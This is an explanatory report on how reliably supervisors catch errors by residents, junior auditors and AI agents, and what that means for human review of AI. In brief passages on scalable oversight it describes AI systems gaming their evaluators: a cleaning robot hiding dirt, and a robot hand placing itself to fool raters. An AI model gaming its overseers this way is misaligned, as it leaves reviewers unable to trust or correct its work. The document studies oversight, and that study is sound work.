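# How well supervisors catch the errors of fast, capable subordinates, and what this means for human review of AI

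## Supervision, review and scalable oversight: the terms and the question

Human review means that a competent person checks work before it takes effect, so that somebody can correct or stop it if it is wrong. Hospitals, audit firms and software companies have relied on it for decades, partly so that trainees and junior staff can do real work safely. Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) now rely on it too, with a person approving what an AI system drafts. The approval protects people only if the reviewer notices the mistakes. Researchers have measured how often supervisors notice them, mostly in work by other people and more recently in work by AI.

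Suppose a resident, a qualified doctor in supervised specialist training, admits a man with pneumonia during the night. The resident reads the old notes, examines the man, orders blood tests and writes a plan that names an antibiotic and a dose. In the morning the case goes to the attending physician, the fully qualified doctor responsible for the patient and for the trainees treating him (called a consultant in British hospitals). The attending physician hears a two-minute summary, asks one question and signs the plan. If the dose is too high for the man's kidneys and the summary left out the kidney test, the attending physician will find the mistake only by asking for the result or opening the chart.

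Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent, a program that carries out many-step tasks on its own, to fix a fault in a company's billing software. The agent returns a change to fourteen files, with a neat description. The engineer reads the description, scrolls through the files and approves. *Review output from Copilot*, a help page from the code-hosting company GitHub, tells users to check such a change thoroughly before merging it, which means adding it to the shared code. If the team requires approvals, the requester's own approval does not count, so someone else must give one. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (GitHub, 2026) reports that since September 2026 administrators have been able to let an AI reviewer's approval count toward the required number, though the setting is off by default.

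A reviewer is someone who checks a person's or an AI system's work before it takes effect. The attending physician and the engineer are both reviewers, and both start from the author's short summary of the work.

### Who supervises whom

In American hospitals the attending physician is ultimately responsible for the patient, and the training programme decides how closely to watch each resident. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026), the rules of the council that accredits these programmes, distinguish three levels of supervision. Under direct supervision, the attending physician is in the room for the key parts of the encounter or follows it live by video. Under indirect supervision, the attending physician is not watching but is immediately available to give guidance and can step in to supervise directly. At the lowest level, which the council calls oversight,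 the attending physician is available to review the care after the resident has given it. (In writing about AI, "oversight" covers supervision of every kind.) First-year residents (interns) must start under direct supervision. After that, the level depends on the resident's training and ability and on how complex and serious the patient's condition is.

The pneumonia case mixes the levels in a fairly typical way, with an attending physician who is on call overnight and checks in the morning. Supervisors more often monitor trainees' work indirectly than watch it, according to *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a synthesis of research on how doctors learn on the job. *A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments*, which followed supervisors on hospital wards at one university, confirmed earlier reports that supervisors also do "backstage" oversight,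 going over a trainee's work without the trainee knowing. A supervisor who signs off after a two-minute summary may therefore have spent more than two minutes checking. The participants were volunteers and the trainees were mostly strong, so the study is less informative about supervision of weak residents.

Attending physicians divide their time between supervising residents and treating their own patients. *Measuring Progressive Independence With the Resident Supervision Index* (2010) models this trade-off. Its index is the share of a resident's time on patient care that an attending physician directly supervises. If the resident spends 40 minutes with a patient and the attending physician is there for 10, the score is 0.25. Supervision is at its best level when one more minute of it would help patients as much as one more minute of the attending physician's own care. The model implies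 that busier clinics will supervise less closely, and that they may be right to. But it makes the strong assumption that attending physicians already know enough about each case and each resident to spend their time where it matters.

Auditors work in a hierarchy. The PCAOB, which regulates auditors of American public companies, makes the engagement partner responsible for the whole team's work in its standard *AS 1201*. Before the report goes out, the partner or a senior colleague must check that staff did and documented the work, that the procedures achieved their purpose and that the results support the conclusions. The partner must personally review the significant judgements and findings, and may delegate the rest of the reviewing but remains responsible for it. Supervision must be closer for riskier accounts and must also take account of the staff's skill. For many engagements, *AS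 1220* requires another reviewer, who must be competent, independent and objective, and who must agree before the firm issues its report.

In software, the reviewer is usually a peer. Google requires another engineer, often a teammate, to read nearly every change before it enters the company's code, and one "looks good to me" is enough by default. The change also needs approval from an owner of that part of the code and from someone qualified in the programming language's style. One person often fills all three roles, and an author who can give the last two approvals needs only the colleague's. Reviewers are supposed to defer to the author's design unless they can show a better one. Google values review more for keeping code understandable than for catching bugs, and treats it as one defence among several, so a reviewer who misses a bug may still have done much of what the company wanted.

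The span of supervision is the number of people, cases or AI agents that one supervisor covers at the same time. Regulators sometimes cap it. Medicare, the American public insurer, pays certain clinics for visits that a resident handles without a teaching physician present, but only if that physician directs no more than four residents at once, has no other duties at the time and reviews each visit during it or immediately afterwards. Outside metropolitan areas, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception* for these clinics allows the physician to do this by video. GitHub's instructions for reviewing an agent's work give no comparable number.

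### Scalable oversight, and where human judgement enters

The phrase "scalable oversight" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which explains it with the example of a robot that cleans offices. The owner wants an office that would please someone who inspected it for a few hours. Nobody has time to inspect every attempt the robot learns from that carefully, so training relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained this way can score well by hiding the mess under the rug.

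In that account, supervisors lack time. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, focus instead on how to supervise systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. Both problems matter in this report, so "scalable oversight" here means methods meant to let people accurately supervise AI systems that outperform them or produce more than they can read. Many of the proposed methods use AI to help the supervisor. In debate, for example, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments. Other methods, reviewed in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), break a hard evaluation into simpler pieces that people can supervise and then recombine.

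People judge an AI system's outputs at two points, one of which is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system is trained further to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) list reasons why the ratings go wrong: raters are short of time or attention, they see only part of the situation, the task is too hard for them to judge, or the output misleads them. In one example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. The raters saw only flat images, and the hand learned to place itself in their line of sight to the object instead of reaching for it.

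The other point is approval before use, as with the billing software. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned that if a person must clear an agent's risky actions, there may be too many to judge, or they may come too fast. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found no documented case of a leading AI developer using the special protocols of scalable oversight in production. They also point out that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand what those systems can and cannot do, but is vague about how well they must understand this.

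A mistake has different consequences at the two points. A reviewer who wrongly approves a code change lets one fault through, while a rater who keeps rewarding a certain kind of fault trains the system to produce more of it.

### What "fast" and "capable" mean

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, attributes the problem of oversight to the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of judging complex behaviour. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between agents that act faster than a person can review and agents that work outside the reviewer's expertise.

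Subordinates are fast, in this sense, when they produce more work than their reviewer has time to check. Four residents who each work at an ordinary pace can together be too fast for one attending physician. In software, output has risen abruptly. *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If a colleague once needed an hour a day to read one engineer's changes, reading them at the same speed would now take eight hours. Anthropic cautions that lines of code exaggerate the gain in productivity, but this matters less for review because the reviewer still has to read those lines.

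A subordinate is capable when its errors are rare, plausible or beyond the reviewer's own knowledge. When errors are rare, most checks find nothing. Plausible errors look like correct work, so the reviewer has to look closely even when nothing seems wrong. When errors are beyond the reviewer's knowledge, more time would not help. One of several differences between trainees and AI is that an attending physician usually knows more medicine than the resident, whereas an AI system may know more than its reviewer.

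Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives the plausible error a mathematical form. A person compares two AI answers. Let Δ be the difference in quality that the person would see after full deliberation, β the strength of the attention that the comparison gets, and η any standing lean, say toward the longer answer. The log-odds of choosing the better answer (the logarithm of the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it) are then

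η + βΔ

Suppose η is zero. If two answers are nearly equal (Δ = 0.2) and the person attends fully (β = 1), the log-odds are 0.2 and the better answer wins about 55% of the time. If one answer instead contains a serious but well-hidden flaw (Δ = 4) and attention to what matters falls to β = 0.05, the log-odds and the win rate are the same. The usual method of training on such votes therefore treats both pairs as near-ties. More votes help only slowly, because the number needed to tell which answer is better grows as 1/(β²Δ²). For the same Δ, a tenth of the attention requires a hundred times as many votes.

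Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before the output becomes too advanced for experts to understand. If they are right, AI's speed is a more urgent problem for human review than its capability.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Studies of review report several kinds of percentage, and whether a low figure is good or bad depends on the kind. Suppose two reviewers each read 1,000 code changes, 100 of which contain exactly one error, and the author corrects every error a reviewer finds.

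| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes read | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Changes with an error | 100 | 100 |
| Objections recorded | 80 | 80 |
| Objections that point to a real error | 60 | 20 |
| Error rate before review | 10% | 10% |
| Discrepancy rate | 8% | 8% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 20% |
| Escaped errors | 40 | 80 |

The error rate is the share of items that are wrong when they reach the reviewer. The detection rate is the share of those errors that the reviewer finds. The discrepancy rate is the share of items on which the reviewer records a disagreement with the first author. It is not an error rate, because some disagreements are the reviewer's mistakes and errors that nobody notices produce no disagreement. Escaped errors are those that remain after review because the reviewer did not find them.

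A manager who saw only the discrepancy rate would think A and B were equally good reviewers, yet B lets through twice as many errors. In everyday work, the discrepancy rate is often the only one of these figures anyone can compute, because nobody has a list of the faulty changes. Researchers can make such a list by using planted errors, which they add to the work so they can count how many the reviewer finds. Another method is the blinded second reading, in which a second person reviews the work without seeing the first author's conclusion. This shows what the second person thinks without the influence of a draft, but somebody still has to decide which reader was right.

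### Five assumptions behind a signature

In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a 2025 research seminar, effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. An organisation that counts a reviewer's signature as a safeguard assumes that all three conditions hold, among other things.

1. The reviewer sees what matters. The kidney test has to come up in the summary, or the attending physician has to go and look for it.

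2. The reviewer judges independently of the draft. Two known tendencies pull the other way. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits a conclusion one already holds or has just been shown. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to signs that it is wrong.

3. More review means fewer errors. Hospitals that bring the attending physician in earlier, and software teams that ask for another approval, expect fewer mistakes to reach patients and users in return.

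4. Escaped errors are no worse than caught ones. Reviewer A's 40 escaped errors might all be trivial. They might also include the one that charges every customer twice.

5. Review can keep pace with output. When an engineer who had one agent at work has ten, the time for reading has to come from somewhere, or each change gets less of it.

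## Why errors get past reviewers: the arithmetic and the laboratory tests

Whether review can keep pace with output is partly a matter of multiplication. The number of errors that get through is

escaped errors = items × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a junior colleague produces 20 items a day and gets 10% of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors. The junior then makes two errors a day, of which an average of 0.8 get past the reviewer. The table compares this with an AI system that produces 400 items a day and gets 2% of them wrong.

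| | Junior | AI system, same detection rate | AI system, lower detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per day | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| Error rate | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Errors made | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Escaped errors per day | 0.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Escaped errors per 100 items | 4 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The AI system makes a fifth as many errors per item but produces twenty times as many items, so four times as many errors get past a reviewer who catches the same share of them. Someone who receives a single item is still better off, because the chance that it contains a missed error drops from 4% to 0.8%. The daily total of missed errors matters more to a company whose customers use all 400 items.

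Different numbers could reverse this comparison. If the detection rate stays the same, more errors escape only when output grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. At an AI error rate of 0.4%, 0.64 errors would escape per day, fewer than with the junior.

The detection rate will probably change, though, because a reviewer with two hours a day for checking can give six minutes to each of the junior's items but only 18 seconds to each of the AI system's.

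### How much checking is worthwhile

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search. If an item contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Each extra minute helps less than the one before. If κ is five minutes, six minutes of checking finds 70% of the errors and 18 seconds finds about 6%, far below even the 30% in the table's last column.

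Lijo then works out how long a reviewer should look in order to save the most time overall, counting the time that somebody later spends on escaped errors. The answer depends on a break-even error rate:

q† = κ / (c − R)

Let c be the minutes lost later to an escaped error, and R the minutes needed to repair an error that the reviewer catches. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the break-even error rate q† is 0.85%. If the author's error rate q is below that, checking takes more time than it saves, so a sensible reviewer stops checking. If q is higher, the reviewer checks each item for κ × ln(q/q†) minutes, which always leaves 0.85% of items with an escaped error. So until an AI system's error rate falls below 0.85%, improving the system saves time but doesn't reduce the share of items with an escaped error.

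For the junior in the table, this formula gives about 12 minutes per item, or four hours a day. For the AI system it gives a little over four minutes per item, or about 29 hours a day.

The escape rate stays constant only for certain shapes of the search curve, and it drifted when Lijo tried others. The reviewer must also know the true error rate, which takes work to establish. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, someone has to check 352 items and find no errors. Whatever the shape of the search curve, a reviewer who overrates the author will check less and let more errors through.

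Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked 40 short financial briefs against company filings. Of these briefs, 30% contained a planted wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, the reviewer missed no wrong figures. When they gave it as 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs left review with a wrong figure. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so all the misses came from not looking up such a line. The instructions also stated what checking and errors cost, and people may not weigh the two as precisely.

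### Sensitivity and the threshold for an alarm

A detection rate alone does not show how good a reviewer is, because someone who objects to everything catches every error. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate skill from willingness to object. The theory assumes that each item looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Faulty items look more suspicious on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The threshold, or criterion, is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also produces more false alarms. The reviewer needs better sensitivity to catch more errors without more false alarms.

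When errors are rarer, a larger share of a reviewer's objections are mistaken, even if the reviewer is just as skilled. Suppose a reviewer detects 70% of errors and wrongly objects to 5% of sound items. If 100 of 1,000 items are wrong, the reviewer flags 70 of those and 45 of the 900 sound ones, so a flag is right about 61% of the time. If only 10 of the 1,000 are wrong, the reviewer flags seven of those and about 50 sound ones, so a flag is right only about 12% of the time.

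A reviewer in that position has good reason to object less. Suppose the reviewer's suspicion is normally distributed, with the same spread for faulty and sound items. Then d′ is about 2.2, and if the reviewer raises the threshold for objecting until only 1% of sound items are flagged, the share of faulty items caught falls from 70% to 44%. Flags are then right more often (31% of the time when 1% of items are faulty), but the reviewer misses more than half of the errors.

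These percentages depend on the false alarm rate. If the reviewer detected 70% of errors and flagged only 0.5% of sound items, 59% of flags would be correct even when 1% of items were wrong. But as long as the detection and false alarm rates stay fixed and there are some false alarms, flags become less reliable as errors become rarer.

### Rare targets

In experiments, people raise their thresholds when targets are rare, though nobody asks them to. They then miss more targets, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 by having people search displays for a target. When the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, which lists later replications with driving hazards, baggage scans and medical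 images.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one were stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. Sensitivity hardly changed, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because the smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign that journals favored striking results. The team also could not get usable data for more than half of the qualifying comparisons.

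Feedback is a bigger reason to doubt that this applies to review at work. The shift was larger in experiments where people were told after every display whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people are nearly always told that nothing was there, and they come to expect nothing. Reviewers at work seldom get feedback after each item, so Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies may overstate the problem. They cite experiments on road hazards and on cancerous blood cells in which the effect appeared only with feedback.

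Radiologists who screen for breast cancer also get no answer after each mammogram, yet they seem to show the effect. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a hospital practice, spreading them over nine months to keep cancers at about 1% of cases. The practice's 14 radiologists, who each saw about eight of the test cases, missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The 15 cancers missed in the clinic had visible signs, since all six readers found the same seven in the laboratory and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

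The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, if anything. But people may read more carefully when they know someone is scoring them. A cleaner comparison would require either adding many cancer cases to a real clinic's list or having radiologists read thousands of normal scans in a laboratory.

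Searchers miss very rare targets even more often. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed data from a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise, but Mitroff's explanation is that searchers give less priority to items that hardly ever appear. If so, this would also matter for an AI system whose errors are few and varied, because a code reviewer might meet some kind of fault every week but any particular kind only once in several years.

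A stricter threshold causes some of these misses, but people also give up sooner when they expect to find nothing, and their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were present in 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, shorter sessions would help reviewers more than being asked to be more suspicious. Other researchers found that in simple tasks some misses are slips of the hand, which people correct if they can change their last answer.

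### Attempted remedies

The effect is hard to reduce. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including pairing two searchers and forcing people to answer more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one change helped people find more of the rare targets. This was adding short bursts in which targets were common and searchers were told whether they had been right. The bursts also increased false alarms, so at least part of the gain probably came from searchers becoming more willing to report a target.

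Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe more remedies that failed. Showing searchers which parts of a display they had not yet looked at made no difference, and neither did splitting the display in half. Adding known targets worked better. Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one version, the experimenters mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and revealed the answer after each of those. The students then found more of the ordinary Ts, without more false alarms.

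In the next experiment students looked for either a T or an O. When all the extra targets were one letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. In a later version, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often, which may explain the result. A hospital or software company that plants errors to keep its reviewers alert should therefore expect them to improve mainly at catching the kinds of error it plants.

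Another approach is to change how common reviewers believe errors are. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tried this on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images for prize money. The images to be labelled always included 20% that showed cancerous blood cells. To give participants feedback, the researchers mixed in images with known answers, of which either 20% or 50% were cancerous. When 20% were cancerous, individual participants missed about 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells. When 50% were, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. That is an improvement if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as it usually does with cancer.

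Epping and colleagues did better by correcting the answers afterwards. They asked for probabilities instead of yes or no, averaged nine people's answers and adjusted the result using images whose true labels they knew. Even with the 20% feedback, misses fell to about 9% and false alarms stayed near 3%. The method requires similar cases with known answers, like those on a platform for blood cells, so an engineer reading new billing software could not use it.

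### Reading speed

When supervisors oversee more subordinates, as when an anaesthetist takes on another operating theatre, they have less time for each case. *The tradeoff dilemma* (Keen, 2015) describes a 2015 pilot study in which Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues at Monmouth Medical Center in New Jersey tested how haste affects radiologists. Five experienced radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed, which averaged about ten minutes a scan, and 12 scans of similar difficulty in half their normal time. Another experienced radiologist then checked their reports. The five made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and in 16 of 60 at double speed. Five of the misses at double speed were in the simplest cases, so haste made the radiologists miss more than just subtle findings.

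A radiologist who kept up the faster pace for a whole shift would read twice as many scans and be 2.7 times as likely to miss something major on each one, so the number of major misses per shift would rise more than fivefold.

But that figure comes from 22 misses by five people. Two of the five made more mistakes than their colleagues at both speeds, and the significance test treated the 120 readings as independent. Sokolovskaya, interviewed in *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), called for a larger study at several hospitals with a more typical mix of cases. The radiologists Lawrence Muroff and Leonard Berlin similarly complained that many papers in this literature rest on a few radiologists reading a limited number of scans, according to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*

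However, a retrospective comparison in AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* found no real difference in the time radiologists had spent on CT scans with discrepancies (25.8 minutes) and on control scans (25.0 minutes). This sample was also small, and such a comparison can easily hide an effect of speed, because radiologists presumably spend longer on difficult scans and also get more of them wrong. The radiologists also chose their own pace, whereas Sokolovskaya and colleagues imposed one. Their experiment is therefore closer to the situation of a reviewer whose workload suddenly doubles. It makes a loss of accuracy likely there, but it is far too small to show how many items an hour are safe.

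### Shared blind spots

A careful reviewer with plenty of time will still miss an error if they would have made it themselves. Suppose the author gets 5% of items wrong, and the reviewer, judging the same items, would also get 5% wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 of the items, or 0.25%. If their errors have a correlation ρ, and p is the error rate that they share, the proportion on which both are wrong is

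p² + ρp(1 − p)

With ρ = 0.4 this comes to 2.15%, so among 400 items, 8.6 errors escape instead of one.

The same result looks worse as a detection rate. This reviewer judges 95% of all items correctly. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the author's, the reviewer also catches 95% of the author's errors, but at a correlation of 0.4 the figure is only 57%. The 0.4 is just an example, but with any positive correlation the reviewer catches a smaller share of the author's errors than the 95% accuracy suggests, and at a correlation of 1 the reviewer catches none of them.

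In practice, the strength of the correlation probably depends on why people err. Lapses of attention may be close to independent. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, cite an experiment in which people searched for Ts among Ls, and missing a target once hardly changed the chance of missing it again in the same display. A second look is valuable for catching such lapses. It is much less valuable if the resident and the attending physician learned the same outdated dose, or if both rely on a summary that leaves out the kidney test.

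People can also become more likely to make the same mistakes when what they are looking for is rare. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of them, and a majority vote missed more as the number of voters rose from one to seven. In most of the other conditions, extra votes reduced errors. If the typical voter is more likely than not to miss a cancerous cell, the majority of a larger group is even more likely to miss it. A team can avoid this problem by letting a single objection stop an item. Adding reviewers can then only increase the number of errors caught, though it also adds false alarms. The students were all reviewers, so the experiment does not show how strongly an author's errors correlate with a reviewer's.

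### What review leaves behind

Some errors are easier to see than others, and review removes the easy ones first. Suppose a batch of work contains 50 visible errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 hidden ones, of which they catch 20%. They catch 45 visible errors and 10 hidden ones, a detection rate of 55%, and miss 5 visible errors and 40 hidden ones. If equally skilled and careful reviewers then check the corrected work, they can expect to catch 4.5 of the visible errors and 8 of the hidden ones. The detection rate falls to 28% because most of the 45 remaining errors are hidden.

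The same thing happens if the author learns from review. A resident who stops making the mistakes the attending physician points out will keep making the ones the attending never noticed. Training that rewards an AI system for human approval may have a similar effect. The 30% detection rate in the table at the start of the section could therefore occur even if reviewers had as much time and attention as before.

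The size of the drop depends on the gap between the 90% and 20% detection rates. If reviewers caught both kinds of error equally often, the overall rate would stay at 55%. With any gap, it falls towards the rate for hidden errors. The author has still improved, making 45 errors instead of 100. But a manager who counted only valid objections would see a 77% fall, from 55 to 12.5, while escaped errors fell by just 28%, from 45 to 32.5.

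## Experiments with errors planted in people's work

When researchers plant errors in a piece of work, they can measure the share that reviewers catch without having to settle whether the author or the reviewer was right. They can also give the same file to a hundred reviewers and change one thing for some of them, such as the instructions or the author's name, to see what difference it makes.

In *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality*, Carrasco (2016) had accounting students stand in for newly hired auditors and review a file on the investments of a fictional canoe company. The eight planted errors included a missing sign-off and an accounting entry with the debit and credit swapped. In a subtler error, the junior auditor had signed off a test of the year-end value of some short-term company debt without doing it. Carrasco leniently counted an error as found if the student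 asked for more work on it or wanted to discuss it with someone. Even so, the 67 students in the analysis, who had about seven weeks of audit experience each, found an average of one of the eight errors.

The method has two limitations. If researchers choose harder errors, the detection rate falls, so a figure like one in eight depends on the errors as much as on the reviewers. Researchers can also plant only mistakes they understand, which rules out any that no human expert could understand.

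Planted errors also tend to be much more common than real ones. Given the low-prevalence effect, reviewers should find a larger share of them than they would at work. But participants also read unfamiliar material, can't call the author and harm nobody if they miss something, which should lower detection rates. It is hard to know which influence is stronger, so differences between groups in the same experiment are better evidence than the detection rates themselves.

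### Watching a resident at work

The attending physician in the pneumonia case heard only a two-minute summary. *How well do internal medicine faculty members evaluate the clinical skills* (Noel, Herbers and colleagues, 1992) reports an experiment in which 203 attending physicians from 12 teaching hospitals watched a whole encounter on film. Each saw one of two residents take a new patient's history and examine the patient. Some physicians then wrote their observations on an open-ended form. Others used a structured form that prompted them for detailed observations, and some of these had first watched a training film about good evaluation technique. Raters scored the completed forms without knowing anything about the physicians' hospitals or experience.

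Physicians with the open-ended form recorded only 30% of the resident's strengths and weaknesses, while those with the structured form recorded 60% or more. The structured form helped both generalists and subspecialists, in university and community hospitals. The training film made no difference.

With the structured form, physicians wrote down more of what had happened, but they still disagreed about how good the residents were. For one resident, 31% judged the clinical skills unsatisfactory or marginal and 69% judged them satisfactory or superior. For the other, the split was nearly even, at 48% to 52%.

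An earlier and smaller experiment suggests that physicians notice more than they write down. Herbers, Noel and colleagues (1989), in *How accurate are faculty evaluations of clinical competence?*, showed 32 attending physicians a film of a resident with scripted strengths and weaknesses. The physicians mentioned very few of these on an open-ended form, but their later answers to specific questions showed that they had noticed many of the errors. Part of the gain from the structured form in 1992 may therefore have come from better recording rather than better noticing, although specific questions can also lead people to think they noticed something when they didn't. The distinction matters less for the patient, because a supervisor who notices a mistake but doesn't mention it leaves it uncorrected.

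These physicians also disagreed on the overall verdict. Half rated the resident marginal, a quarter failed him and a quarter found him satisfactory. Different standards could explain much of the variation in their ratings only for skills largely unrelated to the patient's problems.

Kogan, Conforti and colleagues (2011), in *Opening the black box of clinical skills assessment via observation*, interviewed 44 attending physicians right after they watched scripted residents. Many physicians compared the residents with themselves. One wondered whether it was fair to expect a resident to ask a question that the physician only hoped to ask in the same situation. They also interpreted the same behaviour differently, often without realising that they were interpreting it. Some averaged the separate scores into an overall rating, while others refused to let a good bedside manner make up for incompetence.

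If physicians judge by their own practice, they may overlook what they would have left out themselves. Kogan, Conforti and colleagues (2010) had 43 attending physicians examine actors playing patients and then rate filmed residents. Those who were better at taking a history rated the residents' interviewing more strictly, with a correlation of −0.49 between their own skill and their ratings. This fits the idea of shared blind spots, but the evidence is indirect because a stricter rating isn't always more accurate.

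### Juniors' audit files

Auditors record their tests and conclusions in working papers, which higher-ranking colleagues then review. The ranks, from lowest to highest, are staff auditor, senior, manager and partner. Researchers who plant errors in working papers usually distinguish mechanical errors from conceptual ones. A mechanical error is a wrong calculation or a number copied wrongly from elsewhere in the file. A conceptual error is a misapplied procedure or a misread result, for instance when a junior doesn't follow up on something odd in a test. *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010) reports in its overview that reviewers rarely find more than half of the planted errors, even in highly simplified experiments.

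In a 1994 experiment by Robert Ramsay, audit managers found more conceptual errors than seniors did, but fewer mechanical ones. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, found the same pattern one rank lower. Seniors were more accurate on conceptual errors, and the staff auditors below them were more accurate on mechanical errors. When the researchers pooled the results of separate reviews, a senior and a staff auditor outperformed two seniors. A firm that gives all its reviewing to higher-ranking staff may therefore miss some mechanical errors.

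A firm might respond by telling each rank to look only for the errors it is good at finding. Bamber and Ramsay (1997) tested this with 35 managers and 39 seniors in *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*. Half looked for one kind of error and half reviewed everything. The specialised reviewers were significantly less accurate. Bamber and Ramsay (2001) later reported in *Research Summary 13* that these reviewers also took longer. One possible reason is that a sum that doesn't add up is often the first clue to a deeper mistake.

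Specialising in an industry helps reviewers find errors in it. Gold and colleagues report that in an experiment by Owhoso, Messier and Lynch, *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review* (2002), reviewers who specialised in the client's industry found 75% of the errors common in that industry. Outside their own industry, neither seniors nor managers were effective at finding errors of either kind. Real teams found fewer mechanical errors than the researchers got by combining the separate reviews of seniors and managers who had worked alone.

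Reviewers usually know whose work they are reading. *Do auditors objectively evaluate their subordinates' work?* (Tan and Jamal, 2001) tested whether this sways them. Each manager graded memos by two seniors from the same audit team, one whom the firm considered outstanding and one whom it considered average. The managers first graded the memos with the seniors' names shown, then graded them again later without the names. Average managers gave the outstanding seniors better grades only when they could see the names. Managers whom the firm considered outstanding did not show this bias. If managers remembered who had written each memo, the experiment would have understated the effect of the names. It also measured grades, not the number of errors found.

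A subordinate's good reputation may sway even experienced reviewers. In *Are There Interactive Effects of Subordinate and Client Competence* (2015), the subordinate's competence influenced the judgements of highly experienced managers and partners.

But knowing the author also gives a reviewer useful information. Asare and McDaniel (1996), in *The effects of familiarity with the preparer and task complexity*, found that reviewers who did not know the author redid more of the work but caught no more of the misclassified items. On a complex task, reviewers who knew the author caught more of the wrong conclusions, perhaps because they had learned where that colleague tended to make mistakes. On a routine task, knowing the author made no difference.

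Audit partners cannot read everything themselves, so they have to judge how much their subordinates will catch. Messier, Owhoso and Rakovski (2008), in *Can Audit Partners Predict Subordinates' Ability to Detect Errors?*, asked partners to predict which planted errors managers and seniors would find. The partners were significantly overconfident. They predicted less accurately for conceptual errors than for mechanical ones, and no better for important errors than for unimportant ones. The reviewers seem to be overconfident too, since *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) reports that staff and senior auditors were overconfident in their own judgements about errors. A partner who overrates the earlier reviews has less reason to look again, so nobody may catch what those reviews missed.

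Carrasco's experiment also compared students who worked alone with students who shared a room with a woman playing a manager, who they knew would not review their work. Those who shared the room found an average of 1.3 of the eight errors, compared with 0.8 for those who worked alone. Most of the difference came from students who had just prepared a similar file, and the groups were small.

### Code with a security hole

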